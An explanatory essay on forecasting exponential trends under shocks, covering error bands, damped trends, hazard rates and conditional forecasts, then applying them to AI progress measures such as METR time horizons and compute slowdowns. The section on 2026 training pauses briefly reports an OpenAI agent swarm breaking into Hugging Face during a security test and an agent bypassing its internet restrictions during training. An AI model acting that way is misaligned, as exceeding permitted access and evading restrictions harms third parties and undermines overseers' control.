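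Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they picked a past year and used only the previous six years of costs to forecast every later year in the record. Repeating this from every possible starting year produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

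Each forecast started from the latest cost and continued the recent average rate of change. This treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so the effect of a shock is permanent. Most of the records were too short to test that assumption directly, but forecasts based on it were on average better than those from a fixed trend line, especially over short periods.

The errors of such a forecast have two sources. Over a horizon of τ years, τ new shocks accumulate. If each has variance σ², together they contribute σ²τ. The forecaster also doesn't know the true growth rate, only its average over m past years, and that average has a variance of σ²/m. Projecting it over τ years multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives

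variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose σ is 0.2, so that growth in a typical year differs from its average by about 20%, and the forecaster has 20 years of data and looks ten years ahead. The variance is 0.04 × (10 + 5) = 0.6, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.77. These figures are in natural logarithms, so one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.77, or about 2.2, in either direction. If the forecast is 32-fold growth, actual growth has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between 15-fold and 70-fold. Future shocks account for two thirds of the variance here, and uncertainty about the past growth rate accounts for the rest. The second part grows faster as the horizon lengthens, and equals the first when the horizon is as long as the period the data cover.

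The actual mean squared errors were about twice what the basic formula predicts, because shocks tended to come in runs, with one bad year following another. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this with a correlation parameter of 0.63. The table shows how the correction changes the example.

| Years ahead | One standard deviation, basic formula | With correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.9 |
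| 10 | factor of 2.2 | factor of 2.8 |
| 20 | factor of 3.5 | factor of 5.5 |

They chose 0.63 because it reproduced the size of the errors. Estimates from the individual records averaged only about 0.25, so the parameter may also reflect something else, such as growth rates that drift. They say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified.

The paper's example is solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 after falling about 10% a year since 1980. At that rate, they would cost about 15 cents per watt in 2030. The paper estimates about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Without the correction for correlated shocks, the estimate would have been about 1%.

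The method also applies to the 2003 debate. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are more erratic, and their fitted line gives a σ of about 0.28 for a technology that doubles every two years. Suppose someone had used that figure and 20 years of data to forecast calculations per dollar on GPUs from 2006 to 2021 at Moore's two-year rate. With correlated shocks, the forecast's standard deviation would have been a factor of about 7. The forecast would have been too high by a factor of almost three, well within one standard deviation. Kurzweil's accelerating curve ended about 140 times higher than this forecast, and growth that fast would have had a chance of less than 1% under the same assumptions.

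A margin of error of a factor of 7 in either direction is not much help to someone planning a factory, but the forecaster at least knows how wide it is. People who forecast by expert judgment rarely know their margin of error. For instance, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

The test somewhat understates the method's errors because of a selection effect. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at each complete record. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then rose for ten would probably have been dropped, although a forecaster at the halfway point would have projected further falls. Even among the 53 technologies that remained, progress more than 11 years ahead was slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to show this.

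### Letting the trend fade

In that method the central forecast keeps growing at the old rate, and the error band carries all the risk. A damped trend builds some of the risk into the central forecast. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, modified a standard method that estimates the current level S of a series and its current growth per period T. Their forecast for τ periods ahead is

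S + T·(φ + φ² + … + φ^τ)

With φ = 1 the forecast is a straight line, and with φ = 0 it is flat. For values in between, growth shrinks by the same proportion every period, and total growth never exceeds T·φ/(1 − φ). If S is the logarithm of a quantity, the same formula damps an exponential trend. With φ = 0.9 per year, a quantity that has been doubling every two years would grow 7.6-fold in the next ten years instead of 32-fold, and would never grow more than about 23-fold.

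They tested the method on 1,001 business, economic and demographic series from a forecasting competition run by Spyros Makridakis. For each series they held back the last few observations (six for yearly data, 18 for monthly) and forecast them from the rest. The average error was 16.2% when the trend could be damped and 18.1% when it was a straight line. The errors were nearly equal one period ahead but differed by about three percentage points 18 periods ahead, because straight lines tended to overshoot.

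Damped trends have remained hard to beat. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that machine-learning methods applied to one series at a time did poorly against damped smoothing and other simple benchmarks in the later M4 competition. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), on retail forecasting, calls damped smoothing very robust. Averaging several forecasts often does better still. According to *The M4 Competition*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods.

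This record is weaker evidence about long exponential trends than it seems. Gardner and McKenzie looked more closely at 111 of the series, of which 20 were yearly. Most of the yearly series had strong trends, the fitted method damped only about a fifth of them, and allowing damping made almost no difference to accuracy. The gains came from the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were more erratic. A rival system that damped every series produced forecasts well below the strongly trending ones and made some extremely large errors. The yearly forecasts also extended no more than six years ahead.

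The competition results therefore support estimating φ from the data, and they give no general reason to expect a strong yearly trend to fade. *Why the damped trend works* argues that fitting φ amounts to choosing among models that range from a random walk to a fixed trend line. In *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, Gardner and McKenzie interpret φ as a measure of how persistent the trend is. But a trend that has never faltered will produce a φ close to 1, whether it will last another century or is about to hit a limit for the first time.

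### Correcting a forecast after a sudden shift

*Forecasting with Breaks* (Clements and Hendry, 2006) separates breaks that come after a forecast is published from breaks already in the data. Forecasters can only estimate the risk of the first kind in advance. They can correct for the second kind, but many standard models do this badly because they keep pulling the forecast back towards the old average.

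One remedy is to add the last error to the next forecast. If output growth came in two points below the forecast, the forecaster lowers the next one by two points. Another is to replace the long-run average growth rate with the latest growth rate. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) compares such methods to insurance, because they make forecasts somewhat less accurate in normal times but more accurate after a break. The paper tests them by forecasting one period ahead on British data from the 2008 recession and its aftermath. The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

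| What they forecast | Model alone | Model with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Annual output growth, 2008–11, from its own past | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Annual output growth, 2008–11, with inflation and interest rates | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Unemployment rate, 2009–14, with interest rates, inflation and growth | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The corrections improved the forecasts of output, whose growth had shifted abruptly, but made the unemployment forecasts worse. Output fell by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, roughly what the model predicted once low interest rates were included. With no shift to correct, adding the last error only carried noise forward. In 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift, the methods that adapted quickly forecast better than the ordinary models.

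This protection makes a long projection much less precise. Trusting only the latest year's growth means setting m to 1 in the error formula. In the ten-year example, that raises the term in brackets from 15 to 110 and widens the band from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of about 8.

A compromise is to use only the last few years. Suppose a forecaster has 20 years of data and suspects that the doubling time lengthened from two years to four about five years ago. Averaging only the last five years gives a noisier estimate but excludes the old growth rate. With σ at 0.2, a ten-year horizon and no correlation between shocks, the five-year average has the smaller expected squared error if the chance that the slowdown is real exceeds about 36%. Below that, the 20-year average is better. Farmer and Lafond found that their errors kept shrinking as they used more years, up to 16 in their main results.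 The pattern was much the same up to 35 years, though only five technologies had records that long. Lasting changes of slope were evidently too rare in their data for a shorter window to improve the forecasts.

It would be better to predict the break, for which Castle and colleagues list six requirements. The break has to be predictable, and information about it has to exist and be available in time. The forecasting model must already use that information, the forecaster needs a workable way of choosing the model, and the forecast has to be accurate enough to be useful. The 2001 forecast of processor clock speeds seems to have failed the fourth requirement, that the model use the information. Kahng's slides from 2002 already showed voltages falling too slowly to keep faster chips cool, but the planners' clock-speed forecast did not account for this.

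### A yearly chance that growth stops

Another approach is to give the end of the trend its own probability. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years and faces a hazard rate of 5% a year, and that growth stops for good when the trend ends. The chance that it is still growing after t years is e^(−0.05t), which is 61% after ten years. The median outcome is therefore still 32-fold growth, exactly as if there were no hazard. But the average number of doublings is

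(1 − e^(−0.05t)) / (2 × 0.05)

which is 3.9 after ten years instead of 5. That corresponds to about 15-fold growth.

Three forecasters who hold this same view could publish headline figures that seem to conflict. One could report the most likely growth, which is 32-fold, another the expected number of doublings, which is just under four, and the third the average multiple, which is about 22.5-fold because the successful cases dominate it. All three would be correct, and all would agree that there is about one chance in ten that the quantity will do little more than double. Someone making plans may care more about that chance than about any of the headline figures.

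| Years ahead | Chance still growing | Growth with no hazard | Median growth | Average doublings (no hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 5.7-fold | 5.7-fold | 2.2 (2.5) |
| 10 | 61% | 32-fold | 32-fold | 3.9 (5) |
| 20 | 37% | 1,024-fold | 122-fold | 6.3 (10) |
| 30 | 22% | 32,768-fold | 122-fold | 7.8 (15) |

The hazard does not affect the median for almost 14 years. After that, the trend has more likely ended than not, and the median stays at 122-fold however far ahead we look. The average number of doublings reflects the risk from the first year. It behaves much like a damped trend with φ = 0.95, which gives 3.8 doublings by year ten, because expected growth shrinks by about 5% a year in both cases. A forecaster can therefore read a damping parameter as an implied hazard rate and ask whether that rate is believable.

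The annual risk that the trend ends, here 5%, is hard to choose. Gott's rule gives about 2.3% for a 44-year-old trend. A constant rate is wrong for a trend approaching a known physical limit. If the forecaster is unsure of the rate, using a single average overstates the long-run risk. Suppose 1% and 9% a year are equally likely. The average is 5%, but the chance of surviving 30 years is 40% instead of 22%, because a trend that lasts that long probably had the lower rate.

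The assumption that growth stops for good is pessimistic, given how often the chip industry recovered, but the model can also include restarts. If growth stops at a rate of 5% a year and a stalled trend restarts at a rate of 20% a year, stalls last five years on average and the trend grows 80% of the time in the long run. Average growth is still exponential, but the quantity doubles every 2.5 years instead of every two. If restarts are as rare as stops, it grows only half the time and doubles every four years. Kurzweil and Tuomi could both have accepted this model in 2003 and argued about the restart rate. Kurzweil's market argument implies that the rate is high and should stay high, while Tuomi's history suggests that it depends on finding new customers.

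### Forecasts that hold only if nothing goes wrong

Many forecasters leave out the chance of a shock and instead state the condition under which their forecast applies. Castle and colleagues recall that the economist Lawrence Klein asked in 1947 whether anyone would forecast wartime employment with "equations of peacetime behavior patterns." A forecast from such equations is conditional on peace.

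In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) analyzes the idea that intelligent machines will design ever more intelligent ones. He argues that there will be human-level artificial intelligence "before long, absent defeaters", then machines more intelligent than any human, then machines far beyond that, with the same condition on each step. He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, as when people decide against the research or ban it.

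Chalmers doesn't define a defeater as whatever would stop the outcome, because "this will happen unless something prevents it" is true of almost anything. If engineers turned out to be incapable of building such machines, or if each generation improved on the last by less and less, his argument would be wrong, and neither failure would count as a defeater. This restriction is fair, and it makes his claim much easier to refute than one qualified by an open-ended "other things being equal." He admits that the boundary is unclear in places. For example, a lack of resources could count as a defeater or as evidence that the capacity was never there.

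Chalmers's condition lets someone who understands computers assess whether a technology is feasible and leave the chance of nuclear war to people who study it. But we can't use the forecast to judge what to expect until someone estimates that chance, and Chalmers doesn't. He considers obstacles of this kind the most serious, and writes that one might argue about their likelihood "on other grounds."

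The missing number matters more over longer periods, and Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. Suppose a development is 90% likely if no defeater occurs and needs the whole period to complete, and each year there is a 1% chance of a defeater that would permanently prevent it. A forecast that excludes defeaters would give 90% however long the development takes, but its overall chance is 74% if it takes 20 years, 33% if it takes a century and 12% if it takes two centuries.

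A forecast that merely states a condition also leaves out what happens if the condition fails. Chalmers says that a nuclear war might set technology back enormously, which could mean a delay of decades or a permanent end to progress. In 2010, someone could have safely forecast that hard drives would keep getting cheaper unless a disaster closed the factories, but storage firms could not have used that forecast to estimate prices after the Thai floods.

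### Does the record already include the shocks?

The main objection to counting shocks explicitly is that a long record already contains wars, slumps and floods. Its average growth rate is lower because of them, and the scatter around the trend reflects their size. A forecaster who extends the trend and then subtracts something for future shocks has counted them twice.

A forecaster can easily count the same stalls twice. In the model with rescues, suppose the two-year doubling time came from a record in which the trend stood still for a fifth of the time. It must have doubled every 1.6 years while it was moving. Equally frequent stalls in future would bring the average back to two years, so a forecaster who lengthens the doubling time to 2.5 years to allow for them has applied the discount twice.

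Farmer and Lafond give the objection empirical support. Several of the technologies they studied had clear breaks in trend. They did not model these breaks, but the errors they measured include the resulting forecast errors, so their error band already allows for shocks of this kind. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. They also found little evidence that extreme shocks were more frequent than a normal distribution predicts.

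But the band covers only shocks of the kind and frequency found in the records. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, and the chemical data come from a book published in 1972, so they don't include the 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of the raw materials for plastics and many other products on the list. A forecaster who had measured past errors in 1972 could have added an allowance for expensive oil without double counting.

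The frequency of shocks can also change. Hard-drive prices fell for decades while the industry was more spread out geographically, and a forecaster could not have learned from that record how exposed the trend became once so many of the factories were in Thailand.

The end of a trend is a special case, because the record of a trend that is still going can't contain it. A long record also doesn't prove that the risk of an end is small. A trend with a hazard rate of 5% a year has about an 11% chance of lasting 44 years, so the unbroken record from 1959 to 2003 is some evidence against a rate that high but doesn't rule it out. The evidence is weaker if people mostly study the trends that survived.

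A forecaster can avoid counting shocks twice by taking the error band from past forecasts and adding a separate hazard only for events that the record lacks or that have become more likely. In the ten-year example, ordinary shocks and uncertainty about the slope give a variance of 0.6, or about 1.1 if the shocks are correlated. A 5% yearly chance that growth stops adds another 1.2, all of it on the downside. If 5% is roughly right, an error band based only on the trend's history leaves out at least half of the total variance.

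## How do forecasters of AI progress treat shocks and one-time gains?

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence extend an exponential trend that is only seven years old, so it contains few shocks from which to estimate an error band. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this trend by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon has grown faster since 2024, and forecasters disagree about whether the causes of this speedup can last.

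### The measure and its two doubling times

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. METR (2026) set out the equation in a March note on its modelling assumptions. Slightly rearranged, it puts the chance of completing a task that takes a person a time t at

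p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/b). If h is 12 hours and b is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, roughly the level of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish several times faster. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals.

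*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that its growth might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) revised its list of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated the doubling time. The table also shows the yearly growth that each estimate implies.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
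|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (3.6-fold) | 196 days (3.6-fold) |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (4.6-fold) | 131 days (6.9-fold) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days (10-fold) | 89 days (17-fold) |

Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is five doublings longer. The trend would reach that length in early 2027 at the recent rate and in mid-2028 at the long-run rate.

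The bottom row of the table also shows how much the growth estimate depends on the choice of tasks. METR tested mostly the same models on both task lists, yet the new list raised the implied growth from 10-fold to 17-fold a year. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

### Why recent readings are unreliable

METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 tasks on the revised list take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

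Claude Opus 4.6 shows how sensitive an estimate near this limit can be. Its horizon was 12 hours on all the tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes without the few public ones. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's record improved but its horizon fell to nine hours, because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and make it cross the 50% line at a longer task length. METR had also corrected an error in its statistical method that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%.

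The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If it shifts them all equally, the result is a level shift, which moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR's more skilled testers tended to take the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

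Even a correctly measured slope may exaggerate the recent acceleration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed through this easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which probably explains some of the speed-up. It can't explain all of it, because the horizon then rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.

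In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

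In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam says he thinks the benchmark no longer reflects real work. He estimates from company data that AI reaches 80% success on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark trend implies tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. A constant 33-fold gap would be five doublings, a delay of about 15 months at the recent rate or 2.7 years at the long-run rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean that AI is improving more slowly on real work than on the benchmark and that the delay keeps growing.

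### Reasoning training as a one-time gain

The speed-up since 2024 roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. Developers train these models by having them attempt hard problems and rewarding the solutions that work. In an analysis of o1, Epoch AI attributes its gains to this new method and says OpenAI achieved them without using much more training compute (the total amount of calculation used in training).

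If reasoning training were a single invention, it should have caused only a one-time gain. But developers also scaled it up quickly, which could raise the growth rate for as long as the scaling lasted. In a 2025 analysis of how far reasoning models can scale, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much reasoning training for o3 as for o1, with only four months between them. Reasoning training could grow that fast only because it was a small part of total training. Once it caught up with the largest training runs, its growth would have to slow to theirs, about fourfold a year.

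Epoch estimated that the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, took about 6 × 10^23 operations, while the largest training runs took over 10^26, a gap of at least 170-fold. If the compute used for reasoning training rose tenfold every four months, or 1,000-fold a year, that gap would close in about nine months. Growth would then slow from about ten doublings a year to two. Epoch thought progress might slow at that point, but that better data and algorithms could keep it going. Suitable problems might also run out first.

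The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has raised a separate concern about the cost of running these models. In a comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model it was probably built from, most of the improvement that reasoning training brought on a mathematics test depended on much longer answers. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of answer length, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplied the cost of an answer. Users pay for the extra length with every answer, whereas the cost of training is incurred only once per model.

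### What happens if spending on compute slows

The trend also depends on spending on compute, which may not last either. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costing $10–30 billion takes two to three years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory, at around $300 billion, takes four to five. Shortages such as the one in memory chips could add to the wait.

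Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's trend. In their model the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A, and algorithms improve through experiments that use compute E:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The number β measures how much harder new ideas get to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. If compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. When training and experiments take constant shares of all research compute, this gives

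growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates, γ must have been roughly constant. So halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the constant γ on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share algorithms but differ in size. A single slope fitted the data well, with γ at about 0.45, although the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

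Their forecast uses OpenAI's own spending plans, under which its compute grows at about the old rate until roughly 2028 and then more slowly. Models would reach a month-long horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, they would reach it seven years later than under the simple trend. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining growth happens after the slowdown. If γ falls as compute grows, even the week-long horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

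These delays assume the long-run doubling time of about seven months. At the faster rate since 2024, models would reach the month-long 50% horizon in early 2027, before compute growth is due to slow, so the slowdown would barely delay it. The effect of the slowdown can therefore depend on how long the faster rate lasts.

The model also leaves out research labor because it treats compute as the bottleneck. Adding human researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could make a much larger difference, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model would no longer apply if better software alone began to drive rapid progress.

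### Are replacements arriving?

Kurzweil's general reply to Tuomi fits this case well, because each earlier stretch of AI progress also depended on a technique that was new at the time. The reply supports a forecast only if new techniques keep arriving before gains from the old ones slow.

OpenAI's published data on basic training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, show one such sequence. The data measure how well each model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years must have come mostly from later stages of training, including reasoning. Basic training began improving again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2. An old source of growth had revived, as Moore thought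 cleverness in chip design might. But the test used little text, and Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement.

Reasoning models have not yet shown the slowdown that Epoch AI thought possible. Its index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If reasoning had been only a one-time gain, growth should have fallen back towards the lower rate. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 130 days.

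Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that large increases in reasoning training had made progress only somewhat faster and had produced no very large jumps. The end of that scaling might therefore slow progress only a little. But if developers needed enormous increases just to stay slightly above the old trend, they may struggle to stay there without them.

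AI itself is the newest candidate for a replacement. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes its findings. Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research. One-off causes such as a hiring spree or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they can't explain why it has lasted.

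If METR is right, growth in ability is no longer proportional to growth in compute, and the slowdown model may already be out of date. But outsiders can't check the 80% figure. The published study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR notes that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

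Whether the data show a one-time jump or a change in growth rate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, allows that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged growth rate. That reading no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Replacements for one-time gains seem to have arrived on time so far, though over only a few years. But reasoning training, larger basic training runs and AI researchers all need a great deal of compute, so a sharp fall in spending could weaken them all at once.

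### What two forecasting projects leave out

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts how AI would develop if progress were as fast as technically feasible. Like Chalmers's forecast, this one is conditional. It excludes wars, bans and voluntary pauses, so anyone planning by its dates has to add the likely delay from such events.

The condition also makes the forecast harder to check. According to Naam, the scenario had AI completing software tasks several months long by now, and the project has since moved its dates. If progress falls short after companies have held back training, a defender can say that the condition failed, though a critic can reply that a few weeks of pauses don't explain a shortfall of several doublings, which would take more than half a year at 89 days each.

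The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and people with strong forecasting records when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, given that it arrives before 2100. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert forecast was 2050. Under this condition, forecasters can allow for a war or a ban that delays AGI by twenty years, but not for a shock that prevents it until 2100.

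The institute asked about that possibility separately, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If one person held both median views, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so AGI would reach even odds only after 2050. The remaining 20% covers permanent disasters, lasting bans and the chance that AGI is harder than expected, so the survey has no separate estimate for shocks.

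METR's researchers are cautious about extending their own trend. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against projecting it much beyond tasks that take a month of work, because AI may speed up research after that, while compute growth may slow around 2030. Stopping there avoids guessing which effect will be larger.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. On 20 September an OpenAI agent bypassed its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and later shelved the planned October release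 of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses were shocks that the companies chose. If researchers used the time to prepare later work, progress could catch up, and the pause would be a temporary departure from the trend. If the time was lost, the pause would cause a level shift. New safeguards could also slow every later training run and so change the growth rate.

None of these effects is visible yet in the available figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed research tasks on their own, grouped by how long the tasks would have taken a person.

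| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so for success rates in that range, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months that included the pauses. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents. The same report puts progress on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, slightly above Epoch's own 14. METR's finding of a near-doubled rate at Anthropic also covers the months of that company's pause.

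The pauses may have been too short to show up in the data. Epoch's index rises 14 points a year, so even a complete two-week stop would leave it about half a point lower, while the 90% confidence interval for a single model, o1, is 2.8 points wide. A stop would have to last about ten weeks to make a difference that large. On METR's measure, where the horizon doubles every 89 days, losing two weeks would leave it about 10% lower, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The lack of a visible effect is therefore very weak evidence about what a year-long halt would do.

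A lasting change in the growth rate would take longer still to detect. OpenAI says the recorded working time of its safety and alignment researchers rose 77% between January and September, with faster growth after the Hugging Face incident. Some of the increase came from existing staff who moved from other research. This shift could slow the development of later models a little, or prevent incidents that would otherwise cause longer pauses.

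Charts that use public release dates could also mislead in the other direction. If a company keeps training better models but delays a release, the chart goes flat and then jumps when the next model comes out.
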